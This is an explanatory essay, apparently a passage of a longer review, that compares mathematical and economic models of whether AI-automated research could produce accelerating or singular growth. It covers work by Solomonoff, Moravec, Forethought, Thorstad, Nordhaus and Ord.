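The difference is about a tenth of a year and doesn't affect his conclusions. Spending has a surprisingly small effect on the wait. Cutting spending by a factor of a hundred makes the wait less than five times as long, because computers keep getting cheaper. A buyer with a tenth of the money can wait about 13 years for prices to fall by a factor of ten.

Most of the growth comes shortly before the asymptote. With R = 0.1, the community takes 5.3 years to double and 9.8 years to reach ten times its original size. It reaches a hundred times its original size about a year later, six weeks before the asymptote. If the machines did no research on computers, so that x kept doubling every four years, the community would be about 4.3 times its original size after 11 years.

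Solomonoff considered infinity "a bit high" and settled for a growth factor of at least 100 in those 11 years. He thought the doubtful part of the model was its assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, which had so far depended on one radically new technology after another.

His timeline starts only once human-level machines exist at a suitable price. In 1985, he guessed that hardware equal to one brain cost $10 million, so ten thousand machines would cost $100 billion. If that cost halved every four years, it would fall to $100 million by 2025. Spending $10 million a year would then correspond to R = 0.1 and put the asymptote in about 2036.

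Solomonoff thought the main obstacle to AI was the lack of a general theory of problem solving, not hardware, and that developing one might take from 1 to 50 years. In a note on the essay, its transcriber adds up Solomonoff's estimates for this and the later milestones, which put a machine community equal to the human one between 2011 and 2065. That 54-year range is about five times as long as the 11 years that follow.

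### A gradual start

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, has machines contribute to research from the beginning. Computers do all the work in the equations that he put to Kurzweil, but in the version he considered most realistic, people add to the world's knowledge W at a steady rate of 1, and computers add to it in proportion to their speed V:

V = e^W and dW/dt = 1 + V, so V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1) for t below 0

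Suppose people alone would double computer speed every two years. Thirteen years before the asymptote, machines do about 1% as much research as people. Five years before it, they do about 21% as much, so computer speed is growing only a fifth faster than it would without them. They match the human contribution two years before the asymptote. In this model, the feedback loop would be hard to notice in the growth figures for most of its history.

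Moravec also asked how weak the link between knowledge and computing could be before the asymptote disappeared. If V = W and computers do all the research, growth is exponential. If V = W², perhaps because better knowledge raises both the power of each computer and the number of computers, there is an asymptote. Moravec found the cases in between hard to analyse and guessed that their growth would be "non-computably rapid".

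If dW/dt = W^p, the time W takes to reach infinity is the integral of 1/W^p, which is finite for every p above 1. There is an asymptote even at p = 1.01, but it is a very long way off. W would grow by a factor of about 10^30 before its percentage growth rate doubled, and a real process would almost certainly have hit some limit by then.

### The model of automated research

Solomonoff assumed that twice as many researchers always make progress twice as fast, however advanced the technology already is. The model most researchers now use comes from growth economics and relaxes both parts of this assumption:

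dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of AI software, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ, usually below 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work or getting in each other's way. With λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β accounts for improvements getting harder to find as software gets better, as evidence from many fields suggests they do.

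Dividing by A gives the growth rate, δL^λ/A^β. If the researchers are people and their number stays constant, growth slows because A rises and L doesn't. If the number of researchers grows at a rate of n a year, software settles into exponential growth at λn/β a year, the rate at which L^λ and A^β rise equally fast.

Now let AI supply the labour. If software is twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many automated researchers, so L = CA, where C depends on the stock of computers and stays fixed. Substituting this gives

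dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The growth rate is now δC^λ A^(λ−β). If λ is smaller than β, growth slows as software improves, even though machines do all the work. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises with A, and growth is singular. The asymptote then comes after

T = 1/((λ − β)g₀)

where g₀ is the growth rate when the machines take over. Solomonoff's assumption corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 0, which is far above the threshold.

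Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, expresses the same threshold using the ratio r = λ/β. Growth accelerates if r is above 1. Researchers can estimate r from data. While humans do the research, software grows at λ/β times the growth rate of the research workforce, so r is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research input.

But r alone doesn't determine when the asymptote comes. If growth starts at 100% a year and r is 1.2, the asymptote is 10 years away when λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, but 20 years away when λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25.

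### Is r above 1?

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson argued from empirical evidence that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden then estimated r at a median of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They started with computer vision data, in which training efficiency had doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers, and adjusted that figure five times.

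| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| None (computer-vision data) | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable, so double the figure | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning and other improvements after training add more | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer look for easy gains at new scales of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

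The final r depends more on the adjustments than on the data. For the doubling in the second row, Davidson and Houlden had two estimates, about 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and about 2.5 from studies of human productivity. They gave more weight to the experiments but used 2. With the other steps unchanged, 1.7 gives a final r of about 1.02, almost exactly at the threshold, and 2.5 gives 1.5.

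Davidson and Houlden put the chance that progress accelerates at about 60%. They took their median estimate, set limits three times lower and three times higher, and spread the probability evenly between them on a logarithmic scale. This puts 58% of the probability above 1, the threshold for acceleration. The figure expresses their uncertainty reasonably well, but it is not a measurement.

The data on research input are also poor. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* points out that counts of research papers miss ideas that come from other fields or pass from universities to AI companies, so they may understate the true input. The essay also finds that estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models fall on both sides of 1, and proposes targeted experiments to narrow them down.

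The exponent λ may not stay constant either. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* disputes the usual assumption that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. A value of λ estimated from thousands of people may be far too high for a billion copies of a program. According to the article, automated research will probably still produce an explosion, but the usual empirical case for one is weaker than it looks.

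Computing power raises a similar problem. Davidson and Houlden multiply λ by 0.5 because research takes two inputs, labour and computers for experiments. Their formula assumes that enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of computers. If it can't, progress with a fixed stock of computers has a speed limit, however many researchers there are. A laboratory that can run only 100 large experiments a year won't learn much faster by hiring more people to plan them. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes "hot debates" on this question. In reply, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* notes that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so the machines might be able to run more experiments on the same computers.

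### How much the loop adds

Davidson and Houlden simulated what happens after a company replaces each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. This gives the company 900 times as much research labour, but in their simple model progress becomes only about 15 times faster. The extra copies speed it up by a factor of 2.8 and the faster thinking by a factor of 5.5. They also cite a survey of five researchers, whose average answers implied a speed-up of 10 or 28 times for software, depending on how the question was asked. Davidson and Houlden chose a cautious median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32.

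The feedback loop begins after this jump and is surprisingly weak at their median values. They assume that software currently doubles every three months, so an eightfold speed-up makes the first doubling take about 11 days. Each later doubling takes 3.4% less time than the one before. If nothing else changed, software would reach infinity in about 11 months, but it would have to improve a millionfold before the pace of progress doubled.

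Forethought's simulation limits this growth with a ceiling 6 to 16 factors of ten above the software that starts the process, and r falls steadily to zero as software approaches it. Starting from 1.2, r drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance, and progress then begins to slow. So with every parameter at its median, the pace never doubles again after the initial jump. Most of the speed-up comes from replacing people with a much larger and faster workforce, not from the loop. The result looks more like a large jump in the growth rate followed by a slowdown than like a hyperbola.

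A larger r or a more distant ceiling gives more dramatic results. Across all the simulations, the chance of at least three years of AI progress, at the recent rate, within one year is about 60%, and the chance of at least ten years of progress is about 20%. The chances of fitting the same amounts of progress into four months are about 40% and 10%. Davidson and Houlden don't think thirty years of progress could happen in one year without a fundamentally new approach to AI.

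They also say they have little faith in the specific numbers. Their estimate of the distance to the ceiling is largely guesswork, based on comparisons with the human brain, such as how little data a person learns from and how slowly signals travel between neurons. Assuming a fixed number of computers makes the forecast cautious, but assuming no human delays, such as those for safety checks, makes it aggressive.

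### Software, chips and factories

AI can also improve the computers it runs on. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three feedback loops. They expect AI to automate software research first, then chip design, then the physical work of making chips.

| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | Room for improvement |
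|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms, data and training methods | About 3 months to train a new model | About 50% | 13 factors of ten |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips and ways to make them | Many months to produce the new chips in quantity | About 65% | 6 factors of ten |
| Chip production | Builds and runs factories, using robots | Years to build a factory | About 80% | 5 factors of ten, plus 9 with all the sun's energy |

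If the software loop is strong enough by itself, it produces a software intelligence explosion. The result is an AI-technology explosion if the loop needs help from better chips, and a full-stack explosion if it also needs robots to build more chips. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology together, and about 90% for all three loops. These figures leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles. Davidson and colleagues use "explosion" for any feedback loop that leads to fast progress, so an explosion could occur without acceleration after the initial jump.

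The feedback loops most likely to accelerate are also the slowest. When robots build robots, for example, twice as many can build twice as many new ones, so their number grows exponentially, and any improvement in their design makes growth faster than exponential. But each round takes years if it involves a new factory. Similarly, Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone would dramatically raise growth across the whole economy, whereas automating research would speed up that change but might not be enough to cause it.

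Two feedback loops that are each too weak to cause an intelligence explosion can cause one together. Suppose the amount of machine labour is proportional to software efficiency times hardware performance, so that its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates. Software efficiency grows r₁ times as fast as labour, and hardware performance grows r₂ times as fast. Growth is steady only if r₁ + r₂ = 1. If both ratios are 0.6, neither loop can sustain acceleration alone, but their sum is 1.2, so growth keeps speeding up.

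*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea into a general model in which research in one sector raises the productivity of research in others. The model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth is explosive if the two kinds of feedback together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produced a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks didn't prevent it, provided automation spread fast enough. The result makes a low r for software less reassuring, but it depends on the equations holding at levels of technology nobody has observed.

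### The interval and the date

All these models describe what happens after a trigger, but their forecasts of how long it takes range from seconds to decades. Chalmers allowed decades for each of his later steps, although he thought years would not be unreasonable. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 of an explosion lasting "months or years, or days or seconds", and in 2014 Bostrom found a transition of days or weeks from human-level AI to superintelligence plausible. Forethought considers its own forecast more conservative than Bostrom's. The forecasts differ partly because they use different endpoints, since three years' worth of progress is a much smaller change than Chalmers's gap between a mouse and a person.

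The models don't predict when the trigger will come. T is measured from the day machines take over the research. If T is two years, the asymptote is in 2030 if that day is in 2028, and in 2130 if it is in 2128, with the same values of λ and β. Chalmers thought the chance of human-level AI before 2100 was somewhat above one half. He distrusted forecasts based on hardware because he considered software the bigger obstacle.

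Forecasters who name a year therefore need another kind of evidence. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* cites two influential forecasts of superintelligence through recursive self-improvement by 2027 or the end of the decade. One is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. Its supporting research relies less on estimates of r than on estimates of how long human researchers would need to build superhuman AI without AI's help.

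The trigger may also happen gradually rather than on a single day. AI companies already use AI to speed up their research, and some of the easiest improvements may be gone by the time that research is fully automated. Davidson and colleagues suggest measuring the transition by comparing how much progress would speed up if the number of AIs doing research rose by 1% with how much it would speed up if the number of human researchers rose by 1%. The transition would begin when the AI effect first exceeds a tenth of the human effect, and end when it exceeds nine tenths. They think this could take anywhere from months to decades.

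## The case that progress slows down

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and questions only how fast they would improve after that. He sets aside the doubts of many other critics, who question whether machines will match human intelligence soon or whether "general intelligence" means anything definite.

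He attacks the assumption that the intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate and keep doing so until they are hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. Many things grow quickly for a while and then level off, as world population has begun to do and as Modis's logistic curve implies technology will. Even a doubling every two years may be too slow for an intelligence explosion, so most accounts of one rely on faster-than-exponential growth.

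Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that progress will keep speeding up. First, a claim this unusual needs unusually strong evidence. Second, ideas for improvement get harder to find. Third, one bottleneck can hold up the whole process. Fourth, physical limits, such as heat and the size of atoms, constrain improvement. Fifth, intelligence rises more slowly than the computing power behind it.

The demand for strong evidence weakens only the super-exponential versions of the rate claim, because steady exponential growth is common in technology. None of the five reasons is about a date. Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may not much affect research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". If human-level machines are that close, the timing claim could be true even if he is right about everything else.

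Thorstad also thinks the defenders have offered very little evidence that growth would last. Chalmers supported his premise that design ability rises in proportion to intelligence with the example of Alan Turing, who was only modestly better at design than an average person, yet designed a computer where the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when all the easy discoveries were still available. Some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was and far worse at designing computers, so the two abilities don't simply rise together. This seems right, and it leaves Chalmers's premise with hardly any support, though it doesn't show that the premise is false.

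### Ideas get harder to find

The best evidence of diminishing returns to research comes from economics. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divide growth into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Research productivity is the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. The number of researchers is calculated as research spending divided by the wages of highly educated workers, so that the count is consistent across fields and decades.

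Bloom and colleagues measure progress in computer chips by the growth rate given by Moore's law. That rate stayed roughly constant for decades, but keeping it constant took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell by the same factor. They found similar declines wherever they looked. For the United States as a whole, they estimate that research effort has to double every 13 years to keep income per person growing steadily. Thorstad cites two further cases from other studies. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

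Between 1971 and 2014, chips doubled about 21 times while the number of researchers doubled about four times. If the research workforce had stayed at its 1971 size, and if twice as many researchers always work twice as fast, chips would have doubled only about ten times by 2014, and the doubling time would have stretched from two years to almost eight. So companies kept Moore's law going only by hiring more researchers, which they can't do forever if the world's population stops growing.

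However, the models of automated research already include diminishing returns, as well as a workforce that grows as the technology improves. If every doubling of a technology also doubles the number of researchers, Forethought's condition for acceleration (r above 1) is that each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the one before.

| Field | Research needed for each doubling, compared with the previous one | What happens if each doubling also doubles the researchers |
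|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971 to 2014 | 1.14 times as much | Progress speeds up |
| AI software, at Forethought's median estimate | 1.8 times as much | Progress speeds up slightly |
| US income per person | 6.5 times as much | Progress slows down |

The last figure follows from the 13-year estimate. At 2% a year, income takes 35 years to double, and research effort grows about 6.5-fold in that time.

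The 18-fold figure for chips is probably the most famous evidence that ideas are getting harder to find, yet by this measure it favours acceleration. That support is limited, because a chip with twice as many transistors doesn't automatically supply twice as many researchers, and chip companies also need factories. The income figure may be too pessimistic, because it leaves out that a growing economy can build more machines as well as better ones. But the table shows that diminishing returns alone don't settle the argument. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. He is right that better fishermen don't change what is in the pond, but they may still catch more fish each year if their numbers grow quickly enough.

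Whether progress appears to be slowing also depends on the benchmark. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions whether economists should judge research by percentage growth. A modern chip engineer adds far more transistors in a year than one in 1971 did, even though the percentage gain per engineer is much smaller.

That difference also affects Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom. In 2014 Bostrom proposed that intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort applied divided by "recalcitrance", which is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. He supposed that computing had doubled every 18 months with constant effort. Recalcitrance would then fall in inverse proportion to intelligence, and once the machine itself supplied the effort, its intelligence would follow a hyperbola:

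dI/dt = effort / recalcitrance ∝ I / (1/I) = I²

Thorstad objects that the effort was not constant but rose 18-fold, and concludes that hardware's recalcitrance has been increasing. The effort needed for each doubling did rise, but Bostrom defines recalcitrance by the effort needed for each added unit. Chips had about three million times as many transistors at the end of the period as at the start, so a doubling at the end added about three million times as many transistors as one at the start, for 18 times the effort. The effort per added transistor therefore fell by a factor of more than 100,000. Correcting Bostrom's equation for the extra effort changes I² to roughly I^1.8, and the equation still has an asymptote. Thorstad's other objection, that transistors are not intelligence, is much more damaging.

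### Computing power and intelligence

The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in proportion to transistor counts, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which few people would say happened. Thorstad cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues that covered chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, the computing power researchers used grew exponentially, but performance improved only linearly. If intelligence behaves the same way, even exponential growth in intelligence would need super-exponential growth in computing power.

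Whether growth is linear depends on the scale, though. Elo ratings measure the strength of chess players, and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A program whose rating rises by 400 points every decade therefore multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by ten every decade, which is exponential growth. Thorstad invites his opponents to name measures of performance that rise exponentially, and these odds are one such measure, though they may not measure intelligence any better than the ratings do.

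If a thousand times as much computing power makes a machine only a little cleverer, its owner can use that power to run a thousand copies of the old machine instead. That could speed up research a good deal without producing a mind far beyond the human level. Thorstad's argument is therefore stronger against an explosion of intelligence, his stated target, than against accelerating technology in general. It also matters somewhat for the timing claim, because forecasts based on a hardware trend will be too early if ability rises much more slowly than computing power.

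### One slow task

Even an unlimited supply of clever machines may not be able to speed up every step of research. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, with 90 spent on reading, planning and programming and 10 on an experiment that nobody can hurry. If AI speeds up everything except the experiment, the project will still take at least 10 hours.

| Speed-up of the other 90 hours | Total time | Speed-up of the whole project | Share of the time spent on the experiment |
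|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 hours | None | 10% |
| 10 times | 19 hours | 5.3 times | 53% |
| 100 times | 10.9 hours | 9.2 times | 92% |
| 1,000 times | 10.1 hours | 9.9 times | 99% |
| Infinite | 10 hours | 10 times | 100% |

Increasing the AI's speedup from 100 to 1,000 times saves less than an hour, because the experiment, which used to be a minor part of the job, now takes up nearly all of the time.

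*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* applies this reasoning to the whole economy. Aghion, Jones and Jones treat output as the product of many tasks that can't easily replace one another, so the least productive tasks limit the total. As the products of fast-improving sectors become cheaper, spending shifts to the sectors that improve slowly, an effect called Baumol's cost disease after the economist William Baumol. Computers became about a hundred billion times faster between 1943 and 2016, while power plants became only modestly more efficient, partly because thermodynamics limits how much work heat can produce. Economic growth over the same period didn't accelerate and may have slowed.

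An economy can therefore become almost fully automated without explosive growth. In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, so the economy gets closer and closer to full automation. Growth settles at a constant rate, and workers still earn about two-thirds of all income, because the few tasks left to them are essential and expensive.

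This result changes completely if machines take over the last tasks as well. The same chapter shows that full automation of research can lead to infinite output in finite time, provided that ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) has a model in which full automation arrives by a finite date, along with an explosion in output, without that date being assumed. As the economy grows, it accumulates capital and data, and the data make it possible to automate more tasks. This is a reasonable answer for tasks that are slow because people do them. But a chemical reaction, or a clinical trial that has to follow patients for five years, limits the economy even if machines perform it.

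In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones argues that automating intelligence could well accelerate growth, even though US growth has been close to 2% a year for 150 years. But he thinks weak links will probably slow the acceleration. People now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive.

A bottleneck limits how far the other parts of a process can get ahead, but a high limit leaves room for a lot of growth. In the example above, the project still became ten times faster. This is the main reason the bottleneck argument works better against singular growth than against a large but temporary acceleration. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year, a rate at which the world economy would double in under three years. A bottleneck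 might allow several such doublings before it brought growth back down.

In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the debate over whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times faster than it does now. They considered nine objections, including regulation, bottlenecks in production and slow automation. Most of these seemed unlikely to settle the question. They concluded that such growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence about it was not yet justified. That conclusion seems fair, and tenfold faster growth is a much weaker claim than an asymptote.

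### Computers for experiments

AI research has a possible bottleneck of its own, because researchers need computers to test their ideas. How much this matters depends on how easily extra thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. Suppose that researchers (L) and computers for experiments (C) matter equally at the start, and that both are then set to 1:

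research = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

If σ is below 1, then ρ is negative and L^ρ shrinks towards zero as the number of researchers grows. With C fixed at 1, research can never go faster than 2^(−1/ρ) times its original speed.

| Elasticity σ | Greatest possible speed-up with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 16 times |
| 0.9 | 512 times |
| 1 or more | No limit |

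The difference between 0.8 and 0.9 would be hard to detect in ordinary data, but it changes the limit by a factor of 32. If there is a limit, the feedback loop stops working near it. Adding researchers no longer helps, each improvement is still harder to find than the last, and progress slows until somebody installs more computers.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Two versions of the model gave opposite results. In the version based on a company's total computing power for research, labour and computers were good substitutes, so a shortage of computers wouldn't stop an explosion. The other version included the growing size of the most advanced AI models, which means that experiments at that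 scale need more and more computing power. There, labour and computers were complements, and extra researchers achieved little without extra computers.

The disagreement is partly about what researchers can learn from small experiments. If tricks that work on small models usually work on large ones, more efficient software lets the same computers run a growing number of useful tests. If researchers have to test each idea at full scale, and full scale keeps growing, they get no such benefit. Evidence from ten years of human-led research may also be a poor guide to a laboratory with millions of machine researchers, which could spend far more thought on choosing each experiment.

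The assumption that the stock of computers is fixed can't hold for long, since companies keep building more. But chips and data centres take time to build, which makes an intelligence explosion within days or weeks much less likely. A shortage of computers could also make the singularity come later than predicted, if reaching human-level AI takes many more large experiments.

### Nordhaus's tests

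In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, William Nordhaus (2017) looked for signs of acceleration in economic statistics. He defines the singularity as the time when the economy starts growing by more than 20% a year. Like the bottleneck argument, his model depends on how easily computers and software can replace labour and other inputs. If they can do so easily, the economy uses more and more computers and software, and its growth rate rises without limit. If they can't, improvements in computing eventually stop mattering.

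In his example, the elasticity of substitution is 1.25 and capital improves by a steady 10% a year. Economic growth rises beyond the range of the chart after about 70 years. This is an odd case for the rate claim, because output accelerates while technology keeps improving at the same rate.

Nordhaus derived six tests from the model and applied them to US data, most of which ended between 2012 and 2015.

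| What the test looks for | Result |
|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous: close to 1 |
| Productivity growth is rising | Failed: it peaked in the 1950s and was about 1% a year from 2000 to 2014 |
| Capital earns a rising share of national income | Passed: up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | Failed: the ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 |
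| Computers, software and other information capital make up a rising share of all capital | Passed, but the share was still far from dominant |
| Industries outside information technology show fast productivity growth that official figures for computing miss | Failed |

He extended the trends for the two tests that the economy passed to see when they would reach the levels at which growth takes off in his model. Capital's share of income would reach that level in about 2100, give or take 20 years, and information capital would take more than a century. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

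In a separate test, Nordhaus compared 89 categories of US consumer spending since 1929 and found that those whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending. This slows growth in total consumption by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

The results are good evidence that no acceleration had begun by about 2015. *Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post about an earlier draft, was harsher than Nordhaus and counted four of the six predictions as rejected. The dates around 2100 are much weaker evidence because Nordhaus got them by extending past trends at a constant pace, which assumes that nothing will speed up. In a forum discussion titled *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one commenter accepted the tests as evidence against an early singularity but thought they relied on rather short-term data and a model with very strong assumptions. The commenter still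 gave a meaningful probability to a singularity fairly soon. Ordinary statistics also cannot rule out a hard takeoff of the kind Vinge described, because it would have no obvious precursors.

In the published version, Nordhaus (2021) kept his conclusion and also described the tests as a source of early warning. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* has since turned his six indicators into a running scoreboard, with fixed rules for deciding whether each one shows signs of a takeoff. The lab warns that such signs would be consistent with AI-driven explosive growth but wouldn't prove that it is coming, since productivity can rise for other reasons, as Nordhaus also said.

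Economists were still arguing about the productivity test in early 2026. Fortune (2026) quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, as saying that AI is "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data". Others expect a J-curve, in which companies first spend heavily on a new technology and see the gains only later. If they are right, weak productivity figures are a poor measure of how capable the machines already are. A machine smarter than any person could exist for years before companies reorganised enough for its effects to show up in Nordhaus's tests.

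## Whether growth can reach a vertical asymptote

Even if the critics are wrong and AI progress keeps speeding up for a long time, it might not approach a vertical asymptote, because growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time. Whether it does depends on whether the times needed for each further gain add up to a finite total.

### Adding up the time

Let A be the level of technology and f(A) the speed at which it rises from that level, so that dA/dt = f(A). A small gain dA then takes a time dA/f(A), just as a short stretch of road takes its length divided by the speed. The time needed to climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity is the sum of all these small times:

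T = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If T is finite, the curve has an asymptote at that date. A never reaches infinity if the integral is infinite, and Ord calls the requirement that it be finite the blow-up condition. He adds that f(A) must be positive at every level of A, because progress would otherwise stall.

The table compares four choices of f(A), all starting at A = e (about 2.7) with a growth rate of 100% a year. The last is A² divided by a constant so that it starts at the same rate as the others.

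| f(A) | A after t years | Years to grow 1,000-fold | Years to grow a million-fold | Years to grow 10^100-fold | Years to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | e^(1 + t) | 6.9 | 13.8 | 230 | Never |
| A log A | e^(e^t) | 2.07 | 2.70 | 5.4 | Never |
| A (log A)² | e^(1/(1 − t)) | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.996 | 1 |
| A²/e | e/(1 − t) | 0.999 | 0.999999 | Just under 1 | 1 |

With f(A) = A log A, the growth rate is log A, which rises without limit. By the time A has grown 10^100-fold, its growth rate is 231 times what it was at the start. A still never reaches a vertical asymptote, but it would if the logarithm were squared, giving f(A) = A (log A)^2.

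The last two rows have the same asymptote but approach it differently. After 0.9 years, the A (log A)² curve has grown roughly 8,100-fold, while the hyperbola in the last row has grown only tenfold.

The range between exponential and singular growth is narrow. Ord shows that growth at a rate of A log A log log A also has no asymptote, nor does growth at the rate given by any longer product of the same kind, but raising the final factor to any power above 1 creates one. Kurzweil's W log W falls within this range. Ord thinks A log A could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of the total, perhaps because they benefit slightly from each other's work. But researchers who duplicate work, or ideas that get harder to find, could easily push growth out of this range.

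Real progress won't follow any of these formulas exactly, but it doesn't need to. Anbar Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, use comparisons instead. If f(A) is always at least aA^p, with p above 1, then the asymptote comes no later than

T = A₀^(1 − p) / (a(p − 1))

With A₀ = 1 and a = 1 per year, growth reaches the asymptote after 1 year for p = 2, 10 years for p = 1.1 and 100 years for p = 1.01. If f(A) never exceeds a fixed multiple of A, there is no asymptote. Their definition of a singularity also includes the case where the speed of improvement goes to infinity while capability is still finite, which the blow-up condition leaves out.

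### Progress in rounds

In the equation dA/dt = f(A), every improvement immediately helps to produce the next. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a new model before using it to build another. Ord compares this to the howl of a microphone placed near its own loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to travel back to the microphone. Listeners often can't hear such short steps, so continuous equations work well enough for microphones, but the steps in AI research can last months or years.

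Ord calls the length of one round of improvement the generation time. If it never changes, growth cannot reach a vertical asymptote, however large the improvements are, because only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

If f(A) = A², A starts at 1 and time is measured in rounds, the continuous equation reaches infinity at the end of the first round. But if the gain arrives only at the end of each round, A is 2 after the first round, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million, and more than 10 trillion after the sixth. This double-exponential growth is extremely fast, but it has no vertical asymptote.

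Generation times can also shrink. Ord proves that growth in rounds is singular exactly when two conditions hold:

- the generation times add up to a finite total
- the gains add up to infinity

He calls these the Zeno condition and the boundlessness condition. The first is named after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps. Yudkowsky's halving series meets both conditions. Halving isn't necessary, though. Ord credits Moravec with observing that the nth generation of machines need only be n² times as fast as the first. If the first generation takes two years, infinitely many generations then fit into about 3.3 years.

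A vertical asymptote requires both that the rounds take a finite total time and that A grows without limit. In one of Ord's examples, the nth round takes 1/n of the time of the first, and each round multiplies A by 2^A. The times add up to infinity, so there is no asymptote despite the enormous gains. In another, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 of the time of the first and adds only 1/n to A. There is an asymptote because the total time is finite and the gains still add up to infinity.

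A process with a vertical asymptote can still be slow over any period that matters, while one without an asymptote can transform the world in weeks. Suppose the two processes both start at A = 1 and the first round takes a month. After four rounds, or about two months, the process without an asymptote has reached a number with 620 digits, while the other has gained about 2. The process with the asymptote needs more than five years to gain 100, and by then its rounds last less than 10^−37 seconds.

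Generation time, the length of each round, is easy to confuse with doubling time. Suppose every round takes six months, and A doubles in the first round, rises fourfold in the second, 16-fold in the third and 256-fold in the fourth. The average doubling time falls from six months to three, then to six weeks and then to about three weeks. A still never reaches a vertical asymptote, because every round takes six months and multiplies A by a finite amount. If the pattern continues, A grows by a finite factor of about 10^308 in five years.

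Ord's simplest example is a measure of AI ability that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after that. The growth rate keeps rising but is always finite, though people familiar with the economic models might assume that the growth is hyperbolic. In hyperbolic growth, the reciprocal of the growth rate falls in a straight line to zero, at which point the rate is infinite. Growth rates of 10% and 20% a month have reciprocals of 10 and 5, so if the growth were hyperbolic, the rate would be infinite one month later. In Ord's example the reciprocals are 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on, and they never reach zero.

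He gives the resulting growth as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which treats the percentages as continuous growth rates. A then grows about 1,300-fold in a year. If A instead rises by exactly 10% in the first month, 20% in the second and so on, it grows 310-fold in a year and about 81 million-fold in two. In both cases, growth keeps accelerating, but A is finite at every date.

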